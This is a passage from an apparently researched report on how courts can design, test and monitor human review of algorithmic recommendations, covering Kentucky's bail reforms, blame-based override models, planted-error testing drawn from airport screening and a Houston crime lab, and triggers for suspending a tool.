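Between March 2011 and June 2013, Kentucky scored defendants with a checklist worth up to 24 points. A court employee phoned the judge, who could hear whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed only had to give the employee a reason, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist.

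Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. After recommendations were added, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, relative to high-risk defendants. Judges could already hear the risk level before the change, so the increase suggests that the recommendations did more than pass on information.

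Part of that rise could have another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compared defendants just below the 14-point line with those just above it. Those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law, and 12.7 percentage points more likely afterwards. The recommendation could therefore have added at most 6.2 percentage points at that line.

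Crossing the line between low and moderate risk changes a defendant's label but not the recommendation. The gap at that line grew only from 7.9 to 9.9 percentage points, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points at the 14-point line. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 avoided money bail, so the effect is a 30% to 40% increase. Albright's 2024 version gave only the higher figure.

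Albright attributes the effect to judges' concern about blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but a judge who followed the legislature's recommendation can share the responsibility. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because some judges may have read the law as an instruction to be more lenient, and following it also saved them from having to give a reason. Albright measured what judges decided, so the study doesn't show whether the additional releases were wise.

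The state also had to choose the score below which the law would recommend release without money. It chose 14, and about 90% of cases qualified, although judges had been granting such release in only 32%. A cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing, so the same scores could have supported a much harsher default.

People may follow a default even when it is wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that even miscalculated sentencing recommendations influenced judges. A 2024 study by Hausman found that releases from US immigration detention fell by half after the enforcement agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so that figure is harder to interpret than Kentucky's.

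### What it costs a reviewer to reject advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model blame in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. A judge can detain a defendant, which is the safe choice, or release him. Suppose jailing someone needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime does 3. Release is better if the chance of misconduct is below 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

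Suppose the tool recommends detention. The judge expects that if they release the man anyway and he commits a crime, the criticism will feel like 2 more units of harm. This lowers the judge's personal cut-off for detention to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 20%, after considering both the hearing and the tool, therefore stays in jail, even though he should go home by the court's own values.

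The judge releases people whose risk is below *n*/(*n* + *m* + *b*), where *n* is the harm of needless detention, *m* is the harm of misconduct and *b* is the extra blame. Kentucky's recommendation had the opposite effect to the extra blame. If following it reduced *m* + *b* from 3 units to 2, with *n* at 1 unit, the cut-off would rise from 25% to 33%.

Blame distorts uncertain decisions most, because a judge who is sure of being right has no mistake to fear. In some versions of the model, a court does better with no recommendations at all. McLaughlin and Spiess derive several designs that limit the damage:

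- The tool can give the distorting recommendation less often. If judges are afraid to release people against advice, the tool should recommend detention only at a higher risk than it otherwise would.
- It can answer "no recommendation" in the middle range, which tells the judge that the case is close and leaves no advice to defy.
- If the judge already sees the full risk score, the court can leave out the explicit recommendation, which adds no information.
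- If judges treat the score itself as advice, the tool can withhold scores near the cut-off. This throws information away, so it helps only where the fear of blame does more harm than the lost information.

These results come from a model and depend on judges making good use of what they know. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges didn't, and making it harder for them to reject the algorithm might have prevented some bad overrides. A legislature may also want to change how judges decide, as Kentucky's apparently did. Before a court makes overriding easier, it needs some evidence that its reviewers' overrides are better than the recommendations they replace.

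### Deciding before or after seeing the output

Reviewers who see the AI's output before assessing a case may never form their own view. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a study of 27 radiologists in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even if they were experienced.

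Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of slowing people down in an experiment with 199 participants. In one design, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in the third they saw it only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. A court that makes reviewers answer before seeing the AI's advice should expect complaints, and some reviewers will gain little from it.

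Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task, which is encouraging, but the sample was very small.

If reviewers agree with the tool less often across the board, they catch more of its errors but also override more of its correct outputs, so whether this helps depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose that having reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the tool's output raises the catch rate from 60% to 70% but doubles the false override rate from 2% to 4%. Over 1,000 cases, total errors rise from 39 to 53 if the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, but fall from 96 to 92 if it is wrong in 20%.

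A court can improve on this by having the reviewer recheck the file when their answer differs from the tool's. The reviewer of a debt file writes down the date of the last payment, then sees the tool's date. If the two differ, the reviewer opens both pages before giving a final answer. That should correct mistakes by either the reviewer or the tool. It won't work for a risk score, which a judge can't check against the file. The EDPS suggests asking reviewers to decide before they see the tool's output when a task isn't urgent, and having auditors test which order works better.

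Having judges decide before they see the recommendation doesn't remove the blame for departing from it in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. A judge who has written "release" and then sees a recommendation to detain still has to decide whether to go against it, and the file now records the disagreement.

### Reasons for overriding and for accepting

The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend which immigration cases staff should act on next. Documents about it came out through freedom of information requests, and two accounts of its design differ in emphasis. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group argues that this pushes busy officials towards accepting.

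The Home Office's reply appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on how much of the material the department had to release. The department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because someone still has to enter it in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this explanation and let the department withhold the remaining details. Because it was ruling on disclosure, it didn't test how carefully officials review the recommendations.

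Both accounts can be true, because a department can tell staff to reject bad recommendations and still make rejection more work. The extra step gives officials another chance to notice a mistake, but only after they have accepted the recommendation. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. This evidence doesn't show how many wrong recommendations officials accept, which is the figure that would settle the argument. The tool still matters because the immigration system is trialling or using it, according to *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026).

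Asking reviewers for reasons only when they override the AI's output will discourage sound overrides as well as careless ones, and asking only when they accept it will have the same effect on acceptances. If a court has no evidence about whether its reviewers more often override wrongly or accept wrongly, it should ask for the same reasons in both cases.

Recording a reason needn't take long. For a debt file, the reviewer can enter the fact that decides whether a requirement is met and where it appears, for example "last payment May 14, 2021, page 31", before seeing the tool's mark. That entry then serves as the reason whether or not the reviewer agrees with the tool. Free text is easier to fake, since anyone can paste "reviewed and agreed" into 100 files. Even if each entry took a minute, 30,000 files a year would take 500 hours.

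### Who may override, and what happens after a mistake

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the job, such as wanting the decision to be fair. Software can provide the first two, but the others depend mostly on managers.

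Poland's employment service shows how staff can have the power to override a system but little practical ability to use it. From 2014 to 2019, the service sorted job seekers into three groups that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Their performance targets were based on the number of notices, and many staff processed them without a proper review.

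Reviewers may also share their employer's bias. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some got recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from an AI without that design. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests first. A court under pressure to clear a backlog shouldn't assume its clerks will ignore that pressure when they review.

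Anyone the court trusts to review a file should be able to block the tool's decision without asking permission, but not every reviewer needs the power to make the opposite decision. For example, a clerk who finds that a debt claim is late can block its approval and send the file to a judge, who then decides. If reviewers need a supervisor's sign-off to block a decision, they should also need it to accept one.

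The court shouldn't discipline a reviewer for a bad outcome if the reviewer checked the required evidence and gave an honest reason. Doing so creates the penalty that distorts decisions in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. The court creates the same penalty if it investigates only the overrides that end badly, while needless detentions on the tool's advice go unnoticed. It can correct for this by examining a random sample of both acceptances and overrides.

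Reviewers still need to answer for negligence. A clerk who approves 40 files without opening any of them has done something wrong even if all 40 approvals are correct.

### When a second reviewer is worth having

The EDPS recommends considering a second reviewer for critical decisions, who can either check the first one's answer or decide independently without seeing it. The choice matters more than it might seem. Take the reviewers from the earlier examples, who catch 60% of a tool's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs, and a tool that is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results are:

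| Arrangement | Tool errors left | Correct outputs spoiled | All errors | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 19 | 39 | 1,000 |
| A second must confirm each override | 32 | Under 1 | About 32 | 1,049 |
| A second checks each acceptance and can override it | 8 | 38 | 46 | 1,951 |
| Two decide separately, and a third settles disagreements | 18 | 1 | 19 | 2,061 |

Confirming overrides removes about seven errors for 49 extra readings, but it leaves 12 more of the tool's own errors uncorrected. If those errors put people in jail, the court has made things worse. These figures also don't account for reviewers who stop overriding because a colleague has to approve it. Checking acceptances instead finds most of the tool's errors, but it results in many more spoiled outputs and takes nearly twice the work.

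The last arrangement halves the errors for about double the work. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a confusing account statement is likely to mislead both readers. The gain disappears if the second reader sees the first answer and defers to it. A court could reasonably use this arrangement when a decision, such as detention, is hard to undo, and use a single reader when an appeal or an amended filing can easily fix the mistake.

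Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, found that Home Office experts did second checks on 0.3% of the asylum case summaries that an AI tool generated between April and July. Checks on that scale can help estimate an error rate, but they protect almost none of the individual applicants.

### The hours a review takes

Los Angeles gets up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, so each extra minute per file adds up to 500 hours of work a year. The table assumes that a full-time reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on files. The student times are the students' average time per requirement multiplied by seven.

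| Who reviews | Minutes per file | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court staff now | 4 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| Students with the tool | About 4.3 | About 2,200 | 1.3 |
| Students with a checklist only | About 5.7 | About 2,900 | 1.8 |
| Trained annotators | 14.1 | 7,050 | 4.4 |

Reviewing at the annotators' pace would need about three more full-time staff than the court uses now. That is a small increase for a court of this size, but the extra staff may be hard to find when courts already have vacancies.

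The checklist adds about 860 hours a year. If 4% of requests had a disqualifying defect and staff caught them as often as the students did, they would stop about 870 bad judgments, or roughly one for each extra hour. If only 2% had such a defect, stopping each bad judgment would take about two extra hours.

The students also wrongly rejected about 70 requirements per 100 files, and someone would have to recheck those. At two minutes each, rechecking would add another 700 hours, or about 380 with the tool, so much of the tool's value to the court might come from fewer rechecks.

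### Sending only the uncertain files to a person

A court can save time by letting confident outputs take effect and sending the rest to a person. The invented calibration results from the previous section, scaled up to 30,000 files, show the attraction and the danger:

| Tool's stated confidence | Files | Errors if calibrated | Errors made | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18,000 | 900 | 2,700 | The tool |
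| 80% | 7,500 | 1,500 | 1,800 | A person |
| 60% | 4,500 | 1,800 | 1,500 | A person |

The court's current 2,000 hours would now give each of the 12,000 uncertain files ten minutes instead of four. But 2,700 of the tool's 6,000 errors are in files that no one would review, so even perfect reviewers could catch only 55% of the total. Reviewers who caught 60% of the errors they saw would catch 33% overall. A court that gave every file four minutes would catch more errors if its hurried staff noticed just over a third of them.

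The errors that escape review aren't random, because the tool's confidence can reflect how clear the retrieved pages are without accounting for a missing page. Suppose that, for the invented creditor who sued 19 days late, the tool retrieves the complaint, with its clearly typed false date, but not the account statement. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the date is wrong, so the tool marks the deadline as met with 95% confidence. Meanwhile, it may send a person a badly scanned file that it has read correctly.

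The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases, since it may not detect that they are unusual or may have no mechanism for passing them on. Fixed rules can catch some of the cases missed when files are routed by the system's confidence. According to the date in the complaint, this creditor sued 73 days before the deadline, so a rule that sends a person every claim filed in the last 90 days before the deadline would have caught the file. The court could add a rule for debts that have been transferred several times. It should also send people a random sample of the files on which the system is confident, although the EDPS points out that reviewing a sample after decisions take effect is too late for the people affected by any errors it finds.

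Whether this is still review by default depends on who set the confidence threshold. If the vendor chose it, or it came with the software, the arrangement doesn't meet the definition, because nobody with authority has switched the review off. If the presiding judge exempted a defined class of files, recorded the evidence and set an expiry date, the arrangement formally meets the definition. But 60% of debtors would still get no human decision, so telling the public that the system is "human-reviewed" would be misleading. In the EU, those decisions would probably count as solely automated.

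The exempt class can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. A software update that makes the tool report 95% confidence more often would immediately exempt more files from review. The court should therefore cap the number of exempt files and bring back full review when the number exceeds the cap.

The court can instead use the AI's confidence to set how long a person spends on each file. Two minutes for each high-confidence file and seven for each low-confidence one also comes to 2,000 hours, and a person looks at every file. Two minutes isn't enough to read 55 pages, so the court would have to specify what reviewers do in that time. In a debt case, the best use is probably to compare the last entry in the payment history with the date in the complaint.

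## Testing and monitoring the reviewer and the tool together

Second readers, confidence thresholds and longer reviews all depend on catch rates, which a court has to measure with its own reviewers, its own tool and the time it really allows. A workable test has six steps:

1. Collect closed files and have independent readers work out the right answers.
2. Write down the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
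3. Run the tool alone on every file. Have reviewers handle some files with the tool and others without it, choosing at random which files get which treatment.
4. Calculate the catch rate and false override rate for each type of error and each group of people affected.
5. If the arrangement passes, begin live use with planted errors and regular re-examination of finished files.
6. Test again when the tool, the screen, the caseload or the time limit changes.

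### Building the reference set

A reference set is a collection of files with known right answers. Past decisions are a poor source of those answers because they contain the mistakes the court is trying to find. In one Los Angeles sample, the court had approved all six debt requests that had a disqualifying defect. A test that treated those approvals as correct would have counted every defect the tool found as an error.

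The readers should work separately, without seeing the tool's output or the court's decision. The Los Angeles researchers took the majority view of three readers. This works for defects that readers usually spot, but it can hide the ones they usually miss. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or normal. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed about half of the cancerous cells, and the majority verdict of seven students missed more.

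If each of three readers has a 40% chance of noticing a defect in a file, at least two will notice it only 35% of the time, but at least one will notice it 78% of the time. The court should therefore discuss every file that any reader flags before deciding on the answer.

This doesn't work for risk scores because of the selective labels problem. The court can instead choose at random which cases the judge sees with a score, as Dane County did. Ben-Michael and colleagues add the condition that the score may affect what the defendant does only through the judge's decision. If the judge mentions a high score in the hearing and the defendant behaves differently because of it, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the judge's decision.

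### Why the tool has to be tested alone

A court can't tell whether reviewers improve on a tool just by finding that they are more accurate with it than without it, because the tool might be more accurate alone. The results below come from three experiments that measured people alone, the tool alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes the first two, which used the same design for different tasks.

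| Task | Person alone | Tool alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Checking Los Angeles debt files | 88% | 93% | 94% |

In every row, people did better with the tool than without it. But people using the hotel-review tool did worse than the tool alone, and the Los Angeles students' one-point improvement over the tool alone could have been chance.

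The hotel result is closer to the average. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so they could compare studies that scored performance differently. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

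When people outperformed the AI, combining the two beat either alone by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A court that buys a tool because it is more accurate than its staff may therefore get worse results when staff review the tool's output than it would from the tool alone.

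The average may not apply directly to a courthouse, because results varied enormously between experiments and many participants were crowdworkers or students. Picking the better performer after seeing the results also slightly favours that performer, since it may have won by luck. Still, people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied, which is how courts usually arrange review. The losses were in tasks where people chose between fixed options, such as approving or rejecting a filing. Tasks where people created something, such as a text, showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

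The same researchers have since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a version of their analysis that AI agents update automatically. Its October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.35. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

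Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so most of this research measures whether AI improves people's work. A court also needs to know whether its reviewers improve on the AI's results alone. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies differed in other ways too. A court should therefore test a division of labour before relying on it.

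When the reviewer and the tool together do worse than the tool alone, the two review rates help to show why. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but background information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. In a court, that kind of mistake would show up as a high false override rate, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the tool would make it worse.

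### Setting a pass mark and finding enough errors

Suppose a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs. By the break-even formula, reviewers must catch more than 48% of the tool's errors to remove more errors than they add. A court may want a much higher threshold for errors that deprive someone of their liberty. It should also decide before the test how many extra wrongful overrides it would accept for each additional error caught, because afterward it will be tempted to choose whichever measure came out well.

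Suppose the court expects a catch rate near 80% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of tool errors that reviewers have to see is:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 62

At a 4% error rate, about 1,550 ordinary cases will contain 62 errors. A busy court has enough cases, but nobody knows in advance which ones contain the errors, so every file has to be read. If three trained readers each spent 14 minutes on every file, finding the errors would take about 1,090 hours in total.

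If reviewers catch 80% of 62 errors, their true catch rate could also be about 70%. For the court to be confident that the true rate is above 70%, reviewers have to catch at least 51 of the 62, or 82%.

Estimating the false override rate requires a larger sample because the rate is small and the break-even point is sensitive to it. Estimating a rate near 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 correct outputs. In live use, the court has to re-examine only the overrides to find out which were wrong.

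Reporting results separately by type of error and group of people requires 62 errors for each combination. Two types of error and two groups therefore require 248 errors, or 6,200 ordinary cases. Even then, the difference between the two groups' catch rates for one type of error would be uncertain by about 14 points in either direction. Narrowing that to 10 points takes about 123 errors of that type per group.

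### Planted errors in airports and a crime laboratory

A planted error is a mistake that a tester puts into the review queue to see whether reviewers notice it. The tester knows where the errors are, so nobody has to search 1,550 files for them.

Airports have done this for years. The X-ray system projects a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When the officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was one of the projected images. Under EU rules, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

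Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 officers at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real items through. Officers who did better on the projections also did better in the covert tests, but officers overall found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than they found of the projected ones. A catch rate from planted errors is therefore better for comparing reviewers or months than for estimating how many real errors get through.

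Each officer had to see about 100 projections before the scores could even roughly separate stronger officers from weaker ones. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard when the score has consequences for the individual, and meeting it took 214 projections on average. The court can therefore use the 62 errors in its test to describe how a team of reviewers performs, but it shouldn't discipline or retrain anyone because of a handful of misses.

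The projections also became less informative. Meeting the basic standard took 93 projections per officer in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because by then nearly everyone was scoring high. The officers may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

#### Whether fake errors look fake

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers might learn to look for flaws instead of weapons, which could ruin the measurement.

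The effect on detection was small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other officers search the same images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag were easier to find. The researchers estimate that if no threats had lain at an odd angle, the share missed at that airport would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

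The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, runs tests that are closer to what a court would need. Its quality division invents a suspect, an address and an offence, prepares evidence with a known answer and submits it through the police property room like any other case. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the division submitted 973 such cases between 2015 and 2018 and that analysts recognized only 51 as tests. The center's *Board Packet* (2026) lists new blind cases from November and December 2025, so the practice has lasted.

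Reviewers can behave differently when they recognize a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis of the laboratory's firearms examiners. Three of the 11 participants had identified test cases, one by noticing that a supposedly new gun smelled old. The analysis found that examiners who knew they were looking at a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive", which avoids the risk of a wrong answer. The sample is tiny, other researchers dispute the findings, and the journal has opened an investigation into the paper. Hundl and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 1977, in which laboratories made more mistakes on disguised samples than on announced ones.

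#### Planted errors change the reviewers

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues recruited 290 people through an app that pays for labelling medical images. Participants received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. The share of the other images showing cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When the researchers increased that share among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms.

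A court that fills half its test with defective files will therefore probably overstate how many defects its staff catch on a normal day. Airports use this effect to keep officers alert to threats they might otherwise never see. A court can do the same, but it should keep planting errors for as long as it uses the tool, because the measured catch rate may not hold once it stops.

#### Keeping planted errors out of real judgments

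The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (April 2025) recorded that the Houston laboratory had accidentally uploaded two DNA profiles from test cases to CODIS, the national DNA database. The laboratory already had an internal list meant to prevent this. The commission took no further action after reviewing the cause and the laboratory's corrections.

If a test case reached a court's docket, it could lead to a judgment against someone who doesn't exist or, worse, a real judgment based on a deliberately false recommendation. The safest method is for someone outside the review team to copy a closed file, change the names and dates, and reproduce a mistake the tool has made. The copy should exist only in the review software, which should be unable to send it to the docket.

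Changing the tool's output on a live file is more realistic but riskier. If a court changes live output, the software should block the decision, restore the original output and send the file to a different reviewer. In airport screening, officers have to inspect a bag again after the fake threat image projected onto its X-ray disappears, and they may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

A court can plant the same error in several copies with different names to test whether reviewers are less careful with some groups. It should also plant both missed defects and false alarms. Goulas and colleagues did something similar in their grading experiment, where they separately varied whether the wrong score was too harsh or too lenient.

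Reviewers should know that planted errors exist, as they do in Houston and at airports. They should also be able to report a suspected one so that the court can count recognized cases separately. In Houston, an analyst who guesses correctly gets a gift card, and one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. Feedback can wait until the end of the week so that it doesn't reveal the test file while colleagues are still working on copies of it.

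If a court with 30,000 files a year planted errors in 2% of them, it would reach 62 planted errors in about five weeks. These errors test only the reviewers, though. To learn how often the tool is wrong, the court still needs a random sample of ordinary files. About 370 files would be enough to estimate a 4% error rate to within two percentage points.

### What a 2% override rate can mean

Two courts each process 1,000 cases, and reviewers in both override the tool 20 times. These figures are invented:

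| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 18 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 2 | 10 |
| Tool errors accepted | 2 | 70 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 12.5% |
| Errors expected in 200 re-examined acceptances | Fewer than 1 | About 14 |

Two courts can have the same override rate even if one has a good tool and attentive reviewers and the other has neither. Only re-examining a random sample of the files in which reviewers accepted the tool's output would tell them apart. The people who re-examine the files shouldn't know what the first reviewer decided. Houston's firearms section uses this method for some of its second checks and calls it blind verification.

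Even if 200 re-examined acceptances contain no errors, the true share of acceptances that are wrong could still be as high as about 1.5%. In the first court, that would mean 15 undetected errors instead of two, and a catch rate of only 55%. The court should therefore keep adding to the sample every month.

To make any of this possible, the court has to record the tool's version, its output, the passages it displayed, the reviewer's first and final answers, the time spent, and any later correction or appeal. Each signal in those records has at least two explanations:

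| Signal | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews get faster | Reviewers have gained experience | They have stopped reading | Compare catch rates on planted errors before and after |
| One reviewer overrides far more than others | That person gets harder files | That person rejects correct outputs | Re-examine those overrides and assign files at random |
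| Overrides rise suddenly | A new kind of filing has arrived | The vendor has changed the model | Rerun the reference set |
| Hardly anyone appeals | There are few errors | People don't know or can't afford to appeal | Re-examine cases nobody appealed |

Time records need particular care. If managers rank staff by them, reviewers may leave a file open during a coffee break to look thorough.

### Fading attention and changing models

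Attention can fade within a single shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reports that performance on tasks with rare targets often drops within 30 minutes. Airport officers with a high workload detected fewer projected threat images after ten minutes. The EU limits officers to 20 minutes of image inspection at a time. But little is known about how performance changes over that time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

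Reading a debt file is slower and more varied than screening bags, so a court has no reason to copy the 20-minute limit. It can spread planted errors evenly over the day and compare the share reviewers catch in the first hour with the share they catch in the last. It can make the same comparison between the first month and the sixth.

Effort also depends on what the tool shows the reviewer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction. The court should therefore plant some errors with high confidence figures, since reviewers are most likely to accept those.

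A model update can invalidate the whole test. The new version may make fewer mistakes but different ones. If the old version misread dates and the new one overlooks pages, reviewers who learned to look for wrong dates won't be looking for overlooked pages. If the new version makes far fewer mistakes, its error rate may also fall below the break-even point.

When the tool is updated, the court can run the new version on the reference set, which takes little staff time, and have people read only the files where its answers differ from the old version's. If the answers change on 3% of 1,550 files, people need to read about 46. If these show a new type of error, the court can plant examples of it and measure again how many the reviewers catch. The contract should forbid the vendor from changing the model, its instructions or its search settings without notice.

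### When to suspend the tool

A court should choose its triggers while nothing is wrong, and name the person who must act on them. Reasonable ones include:

- The vendor has changed the tool without notice.
- Reviewers have caught 43 or fewer of the last 62 planted errors.
- Re-examined acceptances contain more errors than the court allowed for in its pass mark.
- Errors fall much more heavily on one group than the original test showed.
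- A planted error has reached a real case record.

The second trigger is based on reviewers normally catching 80%. At that rate, chance alone would set it off in about 3% of checks, so with quarterly checks, about one year in nine would have at least one false alarm. If the true rate had fallen to 60%, a single check would detect the fall about 95% of the time. A stricter trigger would detect smaller declines but would also interrupt work with more false alarms.

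Suspending the tool means returning to people with a checklist, so the court has to keep enough trained staff to work without it. The court should also re-examine decisions made since the last successful check, starting with those that put someone in jail or in debt.

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start, Article 26 will require organizations to suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They will also have to keep its logs for at least six months. Courts should keep them longer, because someone may challenge a judgment years later.

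### Walter's proposal to make testing compulsory

One of the researchers behind the grading experiment told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it. When the AI Act was still a draft, Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, proposed in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) that such a test be part of the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. In its simplest form, the test would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. It would also examine whether feedback on past decisions helps, since an experiment by Walter and two colleagues found that feedback improved people's decisions but a simple explanation of the algorithm did not.

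Walter's two versions of the proposal differ on what should happen when human oversight fails. In the policy brief, the law would limit or prohibit human oversight that doesn't prevent harm. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, Walter calls for randomized trials and argues that a system should not go into use in its current form if oversight can't prevent its biases. The article's rule is safer for a court, because removing reviewers who can't correct a biased tool leaves the bias in place. The brief's rule makes sense only where the tool is good and the reviewers make its results worse, and even then the person affected may deserve a human decision.

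The simplest version of the test also leaves out people working without the tool. It could show that reviewers improve the tool's results but fail to show that they would do better without it.

The staff time required is a serious objection. The full reference set of 1,550 files would take 1,090 hours to read, more than half the time Los Angeles now spends reviewing these requests in a year. Using planted errors reduces the total to about 384 hours, with about 260 for reading 370 ordinary files three times and 124 for preparing 62 planted errors at two hours each. A small rural court still couldn't spare that much time for every tool, but several courts that use the same tool could share the reference set and each run the planted errors locally.

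The harder objection is that the test may be unrealistic. A vendor carries out the conformity assessment before it knows who will review the outputs or how long they will have. It could pass by hiring careful lawyers and giving them an hour per file, but the result would mean little in a courthouse that allows four minutes. Participants who know they are in a trial may also behave unusually well. These are good reasons to require the court that uses the tool to run a second test under its own working conditions, but not to skip testing, since skipping it would reveal no more about how reviewers perform in practice.

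The Act as adopted doesn't go as far as Walter wanted. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee them effectively. Neither expressly requires an experiment to show that overseers catch errors. The EDPS came closer in September 2025 by defining effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, but its paper is guidance, not a testing standard.

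The Texas Forensic Science Commission set a more concrete precedent at its April 2025 meeting, when it adopted a blind verification policy for firearm and toolmark examiners. The policy applies to laboratories, but a court system could write a similar rule for its own reviewers without waiting for a legislature.

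## Explaining the decision to the person it affects

A reviewer works from the file, but the person affected by the decision may know that the file is wrong. A claimant knows when she left her job, and a defendant knows that the missed court date on his record belongs to another man with the same name. To get such a mistake corrected, people have to know which facts the tool used, whether correcting one would change the result, and who can change the decision. American and European courts disagree about how much of this the state must disclose.

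### State v. Loomis

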